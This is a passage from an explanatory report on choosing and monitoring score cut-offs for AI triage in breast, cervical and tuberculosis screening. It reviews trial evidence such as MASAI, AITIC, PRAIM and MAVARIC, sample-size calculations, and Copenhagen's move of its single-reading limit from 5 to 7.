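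The AI performed similarly at both centres but increased arbitrations much more at centre 1. Centre 1 arbitrates only when two readers disagree, and replacing the second reader with AI raised its arbitrations by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. Centre 2 already arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall, and its arbitrations rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125. If an arbitration counts as five readings, total reading time fell by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. A centre therefore has to predict a cut-off's effect on workload under its own arbitration rules.

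Arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Of 136 interval cancers, the first reader or the AI flagged 44, while two human readers flagged 21. After arbitration, the process with AI recalled 12 and the one with two readers recalled 8. Sensitivity, counting all cancers found over 39 months, was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it, a difference that chance could explain.

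The readers had reason to be sceptical of the AI. They correctly overruled it on 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer, but in 36 of the 84 whose tumour location was known, all the AI's marks were in the wrong place.

In the decision rule, d is the chance that a reviewer recognises a true case. For the flagged interval cancers, d was only about 12 in 44, or 27%. Lowering the cut-off to flag more interval cancers would therefore add many arbitrations but few recalls of women with cancer. A site that sets its cut-off on the AI's sensitivity alone will overestimate the benefit.

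### Sample sizes from tuberculosis screening

Programmes that use AI to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis often have to set their own cut-off, the score above which a person gets a laboratory test, because many AI products come without one. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) notes that six products have met the standards of the World Health Organization (WHO), but that WHO has not set a universal cut-off for them. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), WHO advises programmes to choose a sensitivity target, then find the local cut-off that meets it.

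A toolkit from 2021, WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, explains how many confirmed cases this takes. If s is the expected sensitivity and the programme wants to measure it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of confirmed cases is

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / 0.05².

With an expected sensitivity of 90%, n is 138. It rises to 323 at 70% and to its maximum of 384 at 50%. The earlier requirement of at least 299 positives answers a different question, how to guarantee 99% sensitivity.

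The number of people to enrol depends on how common TB is. To find 138 cases, a clinic where 20% of patients have TB needs 690 patients, while a community programme where 0.5% of people have it needs 27,600. Everyone enrolled should have a laboratory test, whatever their X-ray looks like. At WHO's assumed cost of $13 per test, testing would cost about $9,000 for the clinic and $359,000 for the community programme.

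Testing only people whose X-rays look suspicious reduces this cost. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025) reports that many studies did this with people who had no symptoms, and that as a result little is known about the software's accuracy at lower scores. Archived mammograms have a similar gap.

WHO allows a cheaper design that combines known TB patients from existing records with a similar number of people who tested negative. It needs only 276 people if the expected sensitivity is 90%. However, patients from a TB clinic are usually sicker than people found by community screening, so their X-rays are likely to score higher. A cut-off set on them could miss the milder cases that community screening is meant to find.

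The Swedish researchers tested the same kind of saving for mammograms. They used all 867 cancers from 2017 but only 4,334 of the 40,022 healthy examinations, and weighted the healthy ones more heavily. Their estimates of the radiologists' accuracy were close to those from the full set. A site can therefore save storage and computing by using fewer healthy cases, but it still needs as many cancers.

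Not every programme can run a full study. The Stop TB Partnership, an international tuberculosis organisation, lists four approaches to setting the cut-off, from "set and forget" through reactive and iterative adjustment to WHO's full calibration study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (2026) examines a lighter form of calibration in Manila's Tondo district.

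A cut-off that worked for one version of an AI product can miss more cases after an update. The Stop TB Partnership gives preliminary results for two versions of a product called CAD4TB. At a cut-off of 50, version 6 had a sensitivity of 97% and saved 30% of laboratory tests, while version 7 had a sensitivity of 90% and saved 52%. Version 7 was the better product, because version 6 saved only 43% of tests at a cut-off that gave it a similar sensitivity (92%). But a programme that upgraded and kept the cut-off at 50 would have gone from missing 3% of TB cases to missing 10%.

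### A procedure for a new site

These studies suggest the following steps for a screening programme. The numbers are based on an assumed rate of 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as in the British data.

1. **Gather representative cases.** Take consecutive examinations from every type of machine in use, with cancers and healthy women from the same years. The 10,000 cases per centre used in Britain would contain about 80 screen-detected cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about seven points. Reaching WHO's five points takes 138 cancers, or about 17,000 examinations.
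2. **Check the score distribution.** Compare scores between machine models, software versions and age groups. This takes no confirmed cancers, and about 2,000 examinations per group will show a large shift. Count the examinations the AI can't process as well. In Warren and colleagues' study, these were 8.7% of the total, and they would still need two human readers.
3. **Choose the cut-off.** Use the costs, a workload target or a sensitivity target. The MASAI trial, for example, set the cut-off for its top 1% of scores locally. If there are enough cancers, choose the cut-off on some of them and check it on the others.
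4. **Run silently.** Two weeks were enough in London to reveal a gap of seven points between the AI's recall rate and the readers'. No confirmed cancers are necessary at this stage.
5. **Reset and keep running silently.** Write the rules for a reset in advance, and check that the new cut-off meets them. When biopsy results arrive, check how many of the confirmed cancers the AI flagged.
6. **Go live.** First test the whole process, including arbitration. Warren and colleagues calculated that 200 cancers would give an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is no more than five points worse than with two readers, if the two processes are in fact equally good. With 275 cancers, the chance is over 90%. They counted cancers found over 39 months, which is how 25,000 women per centre could supply enough.
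7. **Monitor.** Track the share flagged on each machine and the share of reader-detected cancers that the AI also flags. If the AI normally flags 90% of these cancers, it takes about 70 of them to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.
8. **Repeat after a change.** When the AI is new but the machines are the same, the site can rescore its archive and compare the two versions on known cancers. When the machines or their software are new, old images can't show the effect, so the site has to start again at step 2 and collect cancers from the new images.

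In step 3, "match the radiologists" could mean matching their sensitivity or their specificity, and the two can require different cut-offs. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI matched the readers' sensitivity at a cut-off of 10.5 and their specificity at 4.5. Those figures come from a deliberately difficult test set in which 27% of breasts had cancer and readers wrongly recalled 21% of the others. In ordinary British screening, the first reader recalled about 5% of women without cancer. A screening programme should therefore check either cut-off on ordinary cases before adopting it.

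The hardest requirement is collecting enough cancers from each machine. A service that screens 25,000 women a year finds about 200 cancers, so it can collect 138 in about eight months. If it has five machines that each need validation, collecting 138 cancers for each takes about three and a half years, and a software upgrade may well come sooner. Hospitals with the same machine model, machine software and AI version could pool their cancers. However, the differences between the two Swedish regions with GE machines show that pooled results still need a local check.

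### Groups that remain uncertain

A cut-off can work well overall and still miss more cancers in one group of women than in others. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group. They equate this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the cancer rate in their own data it would be about 19,000 to 25,000.

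Few groups reach that number, even in very large studies. Among nearly 116,000 British women, those of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points below to no difference. In Warren and colleagues' study, 25 of 29 groups had fewer than 300 cancers. One of these groups, women examined on Siemens machines, had 35. The process with AI was 5.7 points less sensitive than two readers for this group, with an interval from 14.3 points below to no difference. Siemens machines make up 16% of the machines in the English programme, but only 0.9% of the software's training images came from them.

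Neither study found a consistent pattern of worse results in particular groups, but the smallest groups had too little data to rule one out. The two months of silent running in London were also too short to establish whether such a pattern exists. Screening services do not always record ethnicity, which makes it even harder to check.

For TB, WHO says the software may be less accurate in older people, people with HIV and people who have had TB before. At an expected sensitivity of 70%, a programme that wants a separate cut-off for people with HIV needs a sample of 323 people with both HIV and TB and 323 with HIV alone, in addition to the same numbers without HIV. With fewer cases, a separate cut-off could reflect chance more than any real difference between the groups.

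### Can resetting hide missed cancers?

The London team reset the cut-offs using recall rates because they had nothing better after two weeks. But recall rates contain almost no information about sensitivity. If 8 women in 1,000 have a cancer that readers can find and the AI flags 90% of them, the flagged cancers account for only 0.7 percentage points of its recall rate. If the AI then missed half of the cancers it used to flag, its recall rate would fall by less than 0.4 points. At service 1, chance alone could move the rate by about one point over the weeks after the reset.

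Resetting the cut-off can also lower sensitivity. In the ten-band example, a cut-off after band 9 flags 10% of cases and 80% of the positives. If an upgrade raises the scores of all negative cases by one band but leaves the positives where they were, the AI flags 20% of cases. A manager who sees only this figure raises the cut-off until the AI flags 10% again. If positives are spread evenly through the new top band, sensitivity then falls from 80% to 40%, though the share flagged is the same as before the upgrade.

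If the upgrade had raised the scores of positives and negatives equally, the same reset would have lost nothing. The AUC of 0.98 suggests that London was closer to this case. But it is based on 73 cancers that human readers had found, so it is weak evidence about cancers they missed.

Leaving the cut-off alone also burdens arbitrators, because an AI that recalls 12% of women sends them many healthy cases. In Warren and colleagues' study, 93% of arbitrations already concerned women without cancer. A rise in cancer is also unlikely to explain a large jump in recalls, since even a doubling of cancers would raise the AI's recall rate by only about 0.7 percentage points. When the rate triples after a software upgrade, a change in the images is a much more likely cause than a change in the patients, and resetting the cut-off is reasonable.

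The case for frequent small resets is much weaker. In London, the first reader's recall rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7% at one service and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% at the other within weeks. A cut-off tied to these rates would have moved in opposite directions at the two services, possibly just by chance. A programme can limit such shifts by resetting only after a large change, preferably one with a known cause, and by treating the new cut-off as provisional until it has been checked against enough cancers.

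The speed of that confirmation depends on who still reads the low-scoring cases. WHO advises TB programmes to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and laboratory results, and to track the share of X-rays it flags. In breast screening, if AI replaces only the second reader, the first reader still finds cancers that the AI misses. A service that screens 25,000 women a year would collect the 70 cancers needed for the monitoring check in about four months.

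This check is not available if nobody reads the low scores. WHO's toolkit mentions having people reread a sample, such as 10% of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. In the ten-band example with a cut-off after band 7, a 10% sample would require 7,000 extra reviews and find about three positives. That is too few to tell whether a reset has reduced sensitivity, so the programme would have to wait for interval cancers to appear, which can take years.

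## Prospective studies: the cut-offs tested on real screening decisions

In a prospective study, researchers set the cut-off first and apply it to patients as they arrive. This can show how people read once a cut-off has changed their work, which simulations cannot. Radiologists can use the AI's results in real decisions, and women whom only the AI flagged can have further tests. Some of the earliest evidence of this kind comes from cervical screening, where from 1998 a US approval allowed laboratories to leave some slides unread.

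### A fixed share of unread cervical slides

In cervical screening, laboratory workers called cytoscreeners examine cells from the neck of the womb under a microscope for changes that could become cancer. In the 1990s, the American company NeoPath sold a machine called AutoPap that rechecked slides people had already called negative. NeoPath then asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let AutoPap screen slides first and pick out those that nobody would need to examine. According to Citeline's *In Brief*, an FDA advisory panel rejected this use in September 1996, and NeoPath returned with results from about 31,500 slides.

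The FDA approved AutoPap in May 1998. According to the approval record, FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), it could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review, and it had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated "high risk".

Both shares are workload targets, so neither limits how many abnormal slides can be skipped. The evidence on accuracy came from a separate study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. In that study, AutoPap reduced false negatives and false positives compared with ordinary practice, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

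### MAVARIC: good routing, worse reading

AutoPap later became the FocalPoint Slide Profiler (*The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*). In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) tested it and a competing machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, in Greater Manchester on samples from 2006 to 2009.

They randomly assigned 72,837 samples to two groups. In one group, cytoscreeners read the slides in the ordinary way. In the other, with 48,271 samples, each slide had both an ordinary reading and a machine-assisted one, and the woman's care was based on the worse result. In an assisted reading, the machine shows the cytoscreener 10 small areas of the slide with FocalPoint or 22 with ThinPrep. The cytoscreener examines the whole slide only if one of these areas looks abnormal.

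Assisted reading found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ (cancer or precancerous changes serious enough to treat). Kitchener and colleagues estimated the loss at 6.3 percentage points of sensitivity, more than the 5 points they had decided in advance to accept. They advised against assisted reading, although it let cytoscreeners get through 60% to 80% more slides a day.

FocalPoint's ranking of the slides gave better results. FocalPoint marked the least suspicious slides for no further review and divided the rest into fifths. Because people had read all the slides anyway, Kitchener and colleagues could count the cases in each group. The last two columns cover only routine screening samples.

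| FocalPoint's ranking | All slides | CIN2+ | Routine slides | CIN2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 4,569 | 10 | 3,740 | 2 |
| Lowest fifth of the rest | 3,474 | 18 | 2,910 | 9 |
| Second fifth | 3,303 | 18 | 2,745 | 12 |
| Third fifth | 3,270 | 29 | 2,717 | 20 |
| Fourth fifth | 3,238 | 41 | 2,708 | 27 |
| Highest fifth | 3,028 | 205 | 2,411 | 152 |

The machine would have left 21.9% of all slides unread, and those slides contained 3.1% of the CIN2+ cases. Among routine slides alone, 0.9% of cases would have been lost this way. Eight of the ten lost cases were on just 829 non-routine slides, which included samples from women already attending a specialist clinic. The safety of the rule therefore depends heavily on the FDA's exclusion of high-risk slides.

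Moving the cut-off up by one group, so that nobody read the lowest fifth of the routine slides either, would have raised the number of missed cases from 2 to 11 of 222. Taking all slides together, Kitchener and colleagues calculated that a health service willing to pay £2,500 for each extra case found should have people read even the original no-further-review slides.

These counts exclude abnormal slides that were read as normal both times, because those women had no further tests. They also exclude about a tenth of the slides FocalPoint had processed, which the laboratory could not retrieve from storage. A brief manual check of the no-further-review slides would have missed the four most serious cases among them, so a quick check of unread cases may offer less protection than a programme expects.

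MAVARIC is unusual in separating automation's effect on which cases people see from its effect on how they see them. Assisted reading missed many cases, while routing missed few. Reviewers re-examined 61 CIN2+ cases that only ordinary reading had found. In 46 of them, the cytoscreener doing the assisted reading had misjudged abnormal cells that the machine had shown. Several cytoscreeners found the assisted work monotonous, and cells were harder to interpret without the rest of the slide in view.

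Newer software may help more. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which assisted reading was more sensitive than manual reading and similarly specific.

### MASAI: a second reader only for the top band

The MASAI trial changed both the routing and the reading. For the 2023 safety analysis, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 80,033 women in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to a process that used Transpara scores in several ways:

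- One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.
- For scores of 8 and above, the software marked suspicious areas on the images.
- Above 9.8, the worklist flagged the examination as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists also saw the score of every examination. They read the images first without the marks and then with them. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

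The 10-band scale came with the software, but Lång and colleagues chose the 9.8 cut-off, using the scores in their own screening population to pick out the top 1%. The table shows what happened to the 39,996 women in the AI group.

| Score | Radiologists | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |
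| No score | 2 | 306 | 5 | 0 |

The top band contained 85% of the cancers found. The 490 examinations above 9.8 contained 136, more than half of the total.

The bands were only rough tenths, with 7.2% of the examinations in band 10 and 21.0% in band 1. The locally chosen cut-off came closer to its target, selecting 1.2% against a target of 1%. Because band 10 was small, about 1,100 fewer women had a second reader than if it had held a full tenth. A programme that planned its staffing around tenths would have had time to spare but given less protection than it intended.

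Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44.3%. The saving is less than half because some examinations still had two readers, and there were as many consensus meetings as before. If a full tenth of examinations had been in band 10, the reduction would have been about 43%. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, but they estimate that the AI group's fewer readings saved 4.6 months of work for one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour.

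Although 92% of examinations in the AI group had only one reader, radiologists found more cancers there (244, or 6.1 per 1,000 women) than in the other group (203, or 5.1 per 1,000). The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Of the 41 additional cancers, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, so L, the loss from a missed case in the decision formula, is small for them. Counting every extra cancer equally may therefore overstate the benefit.

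The Swedish counts also help check the simulations. If nobody had read examinations scored 1 to 7, 2.5% of the cancers found in the AI group would have been missed. Larsen and colleagues calculated a 4.4% loss at the same cut-off in Norway. The Swedish figure depends on only six cancers, so the true share could plausibly be between 1% and 5%. For scores 1 to 9, the losses would have been 14.8% in Sweden and 13.2% in Norway. The AI ranking therefore seems to have worked about as well on new patients as on archived ones. But the Swedish radiologists knew which examinations had low scores, and may have missed cancers in them that a reader unaware of the scores would have found.

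Single reading also let a radiologist act on symptoms. Of the 440 women recalled after a single reading, 114 were recalled because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. If nobody reads the low-scoring examinations, the programme needs another way to respond to reported symptoms.

### Interval cancers in MASAI

The researchers had to wait for interval cancers to learn how many cancers a screening process had missed, because a higher detection rate does not show this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results for the full trial of 105,934 women.

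| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the work saved, which is a judgement about the value of readers' time. The upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it does not establish that AI reduced them.

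The difference in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031). However, sensitivity can rise without any fall in interval cancers if screening finds more slow-growing tumours that would not have caused symptoms before the next screen. In situ cancers do not explain the whole difference, because sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancer alone.

These results cover the whole process, so they cannot show whether using one reader instead of two for most women was harmless. Removing the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed while the AI's scores and marks helped radiologists find others. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists who knew the scores to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and overlook fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

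The research team is looking for ways to test this. Lång says in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that they are running the same software on the control group's images. In band 10, both groups had two readers, so a difference between the groups would mostly reflect the scores and marks. In the lower bands, the number of readers also differed, so the comparison won't separate the two effects.

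### AITIC: nobody reads the low scores

In MASAI, at least one person looked at every examination. AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a process in which people read only the higher-scoring examinations. Its registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, lists the planned cut-off as a Transpara score above 7. The trial excludes women with breast implants or symptoms, which avoids the problem of a woman reporting a lump and nobody reading the report.

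*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports results for 31,301 women who had their usual screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Radiologists evaluated each examination twice, once by standard independent double reading and once by a process that used AI. In the second process, a low-risk score counted as a normal result, and two radiologists read the remaining examinations with AI support.

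| | Standard process | AI process | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' workload | – | – | −63.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | +15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) |

The recall percentages come from Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, which describes the increase in recalls as noninferior. The trial's abstract, however, reports that the increase was not noninferior, so the AI process failed on one of its main outcomes.

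The AI process led to about 220 more recalls and detected about 30 more cancers, or roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. These extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis about as often as ordinary recalls in the trial, where the rate was about one in seven or eight. Whether a screening programme accepts the increase might depend on its capacity for further tests.

AITIC used a paired design, in which each examination went through both processes, so the same women were compared. MASAI compared separate groups, and one could by chance contain more women with cancer than the other. In a paired trial, only the cancers that one process finds and the other misses affect the difference in detection. AITIC therefore measured the change in detection more precisely with 31,301 women than the MASAI safety analysis did with 80,000. The MASAI confidence interval ran from no increase to a 50%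 increase.

The design also protected the women, because everyone had the standard double reading and the readers could still find a cancer that the AI had scored below its cut-off. The trial itself required more reading than usual, so the workload saving is an estimate of how much reading would be avoided if the AI process replaced the standard one.

But this protection means the trial can't measure the interval cancer rate of a programme that relies on the AI process alone. If radiologists in the standard process find a cancer on an examination that the AI process would have left unread, the woman is treated and the cancer is never counted as an interval cancer. Radiologists in the AI process may also have read differently because they knew that colleagues were checking the same examinations.

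Like the Danish figure, this detection figure is a net result, so it does not show how many cancers fell below the cut-off. That number matters because a programme could keep the AI support and read more of the low-scoring exams.

Detection and recall differed greatly by type of image. On ordinary mammograms, the AI process found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both rates remained stable. The workload fell by 62.1% with mammograms and 65.5% with tomosynthesis, so a programme that uses both can expect similar workload savings but different effects on detection and recall.

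The share of unread examinations also differed from MASAI's. Allegretto reports that two-thirds of the Spanish examinations went unread, while 76% of those in MASAI, the Swedish trial, scored 7 or less. Both trials used version 1.7 of the software. The Swedish sites used GE machines and the Spanish sites used Hologic, and the Spanish trial did not include women in their forties, but it is unclear how much either difference contributed to the gap.

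Leaving images unread removes other checks as well as the search for cancer. The researchers quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* recommend automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before a programme adopts this approach.

### PRAIM: two cut-offs in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a larger study that did not assign anyone to a group. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara, a German company, supplied the AI and was one of the institutions behind the study.

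The software had two cut-offs, each applied to a score from a separate AI model. It tagged examinations that scored below the lower cut-off as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also prepared an alert, which the researchers call a safety net, for any examination that scored above the upper cut-off. The radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist judged them normal, the software displayed the alert, showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

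The developers set both cut-offs to meet workload targets, tagging 60% of examinations as normal and triggering an alert for 1.5%. They calibrated the cut-offs on separate archived mammograms representative of German screening. In the study, the software tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered alerts for 1.5%. If nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, radiologists would have had about 15,000 more to read than planned because of the shortfall. The 56.7% is an average across machines from five manufacturers and successive versions of the AI models, which Vara updated three times.

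### How the normal tag changed the comparison

Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer, and to the control group otherwise. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked useful functions. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group were tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

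The AI group therefore contained more of the examinations least likely to show cancer. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether they were tagged normal.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
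| Women recalled per 1,000, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group after weighting (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), compared with about 8% higher before weighting. The AI group's recall rate was higher than the control group's before weighting but slightly lower after it, so the conclusions depend heavily on the weighting.

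Eisemann and colleagues checked the method with an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect. They found a reassuringly small difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have remained. MASAI did not need this kind of correction because it used random assignment.

### Cancers below PRAIM's lower cut-off

Radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations too, so some of the cancers among them came to light.

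| Normal-tagged examinations | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If nobody read these examinations, the 20 cancers found in them in the AI group would be missed. That is a small loss, about 1.2% of the 1,679 cancers found in that group. But radiologists in the control group found more cancers in fewer such examinations. At that rate, about 36 would have been found in the AI group.

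The difference is borderline statistically significant. It could also mean that a normal tag makes radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, though easier images would take less time anyway. If the tag did make them less careful, careful readers could have found more than the 20 cancers.

The count also excludes cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed. The minimum follow-up was 200 days, too short to count interval cancers over the two years until the next screen.

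Eisemann and colleagues then simulated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, all of which radiologists had read. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, nearly the same gain as before, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. In the AI group, screening would have missed cancer in 20 women whose cancer it had found, and 1,885 women without cancer would have avoided a recall.

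The gain in detection came mainly from the upper cut-off. The alerts appeared for 2,233 examinations after a radiologist had judged them normal. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues believe these cancers would otherwise have been missed at screening.

A programme that used the alert and still had two people read every examination would find the 204 cancers without missing the 20. The higher detection rate is therefore good evidence for using the alert, but only weakly supports 60% as the right share to leave unread. Whether the lower cut-off is justified depends on whether the saved readings and avoided recalls outweigh the cancers missed below it.

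As in MASAI, many of the extra cancers were in situ. After weighting, radiologists in the AI group found 1.0 more cancers per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 were in situ and 0.4 invasive. Longer follow-up may show whether finding the in situ cancers prevented later invasive ones, and whether any of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct.

### One setting per study

Each of these studies compared a complete process with ordinary reading, at one setting of its cut-offs.

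| Study | How the researchers compared processes | Routing | Reading aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVARIC | Same slides, both processes | No reading for 21.9% of FocalPoint slides | Selected areas of the slide |
| MASAI | Random assignment of women | Second reader only for score 10 | Scores, and marks from score 8 |
| AITIC | Same examinations, both processes | No reading for low scores | AI support for the rest |
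| PRAIM | Radiologists' own choice, then weighting | Normal tags, with automation only simulated | Tags and alerts |

None of the researchers randomly assigned women to different cut-offs. MASAI supports using a second reader only for band 10 rather than for everyone, but it does not show whether including band 9 would have been better. That would have added 3,212 readings, and nobody knows how many cancers those readings would have found.

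A trial of that question would have to be enormous. Suppose the second readings in band 9 would find four more cancers per 40,000 women, all of which would otherwise become interval cancers. The interval cancer rate would fall from 1.55 to 1.45 per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00155 + 0.00145) / (0.00155 − 0.00145)²,

or about 2.4 million women. The two groups together would be 44 times the size of MASAI.

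A paired study could answer a narrower question with far fewer readings. Among 400,000 women, about 32,000 would fall in band 9. If a second radiologist read only those examinations, they would find about 40 additional cancers under the same assumption, enough to estimate the gain in detection to within about a third. Some of these cancers might not have become interval cancers, so the study would measure extra detection rather than the harm prevented.

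Separating the effects of routing from those of reading aids requires a different comparison. Researchers could assign examinations to one reader or two, and within each arrangement show the AI's scores and marks to only half of the readers. This is worth doing because routing was promising in MAVARIC but assisted reading was not. A hospital that copies MASAI's single reading but hides the scores and marks would be using a process that the trial did not test.

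## Routine use: a Danish screening programme and an American child-protection hotline

Researchers usually keep a cut-off fixed until a trial is over. Once the software is in routine use, managers can change the cut-off whenever they think it necessary. Two public services have changed their cut-offs and published figures from before and after they introduced AI: the breast screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, around Copenhagen, and the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

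### Copenhagen raises its limit from 5 to 7

Denmark's Capital Region offers a mammogram every two years to about 220,000 women aged 50 to 69. Until November 2021, two radiologists read every mammogram. Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, writes in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that the main goal of introducing AI was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality indicators stable. The region bought and installed the software, Transpara, within three months.

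Transpara scores each suspicious area from 1 to 100, and the highest area score determines the examination's score, from 1 to 10. From 18 November 2021, one radiologist read examinations scored 5 or lower, and two read the rest with the suspicious areas highlighted. On 3 May 2022, the programme raised the limit for single reading to 7.

In the live programme, a radiologist reads every mammogram and radiologists make every recall decision. This is more cautious than the Danish simulation of 2022, in which nobody read the mammograms with the lowest scores and the software recalled women with the very highest. A case in RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024) shows the value of leaving recall decisions to radiologists. The software gave calcified arteries in a 67-year-old woman's breast 85 out of 100, so her examination scored 10. Two radiologists saw that the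 calcifications did not suggest cancer and did not recall her.

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, June 2024) compared roughly a year of screening before the change with roughly a year after it.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
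| Cancers found | 423 (0.70%) | 480 (0.82%) |
| Of these, invasive | 359 | 382 |
| Invasive cancers of 1 cm or less | 36.6% | 44.9% |

Readings fell by 33.5% because 66.9% of the examinations had one reader instead of two. Each score limit for single reading applied for about half of the period, so single reading would have covered only about 60% of examinations if each score band had held exactly a tenth of them. As in the Swedish MASAI trial, the low bands held more women than exact tenths would have, and about half of the rise in detection came from in situ cancers.

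### Cancers among the low scores

Vejborg's figures run to the end of 2022 and include 53,438 low-risk examinations. The single readers recalled 215 of the women, and 14 of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists found these cancers, but screening would have missed them if nobody had read the low-scoring examinations. At the published detection rate, these 14 would be about 2% of all the cancers found, similar to the 2.5% among scores 1 to 7 in MASAI.

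The choice between one reader and two depends on how many more cancers a second reader would have found. That number is unknown but probably small. Even if second readers had found seven more, each of those cancers would have taken about 7,600 readings to find.

All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. Radiologists could look at the earlier images, which were not available to the AI. RSNA describes a 62-year-old woman with a score of 2 whose single reader noticed a suspicious area that had not been visible at her previous screening. It was a 25 mm invasive cancer. The remaining reader therefore uses information that the score does not include, which is a reason to keep that reader even for the lowest scores.

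### What else changed in Copenhagen

The women in the AI group had waited longer since their last mammogram, a median of 993 days compared with 845. Their tumours had more time to grow, so radiologists would probably have found more cancers even without AI. The wait was 18% longer and the detection rate rose by 18%, so the delay alone would explain the whole rise if detectable cancers built up in proportion to the wait. The delay's effect is likely to be smaller than that, because some tumours cause symptoms during the wait and doctors find them then. A longer wait should also produce larger tumours, but the share of small ones went up.

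Vejborg compares detection among women who had waited equally long:

| Years since last screening | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00–2.33 | 0.73% | 1.03% |
| 2.33–2.66 | 0.64% | 0.96% |
| 2.66–3.00 | 0.66% | 0.77% |

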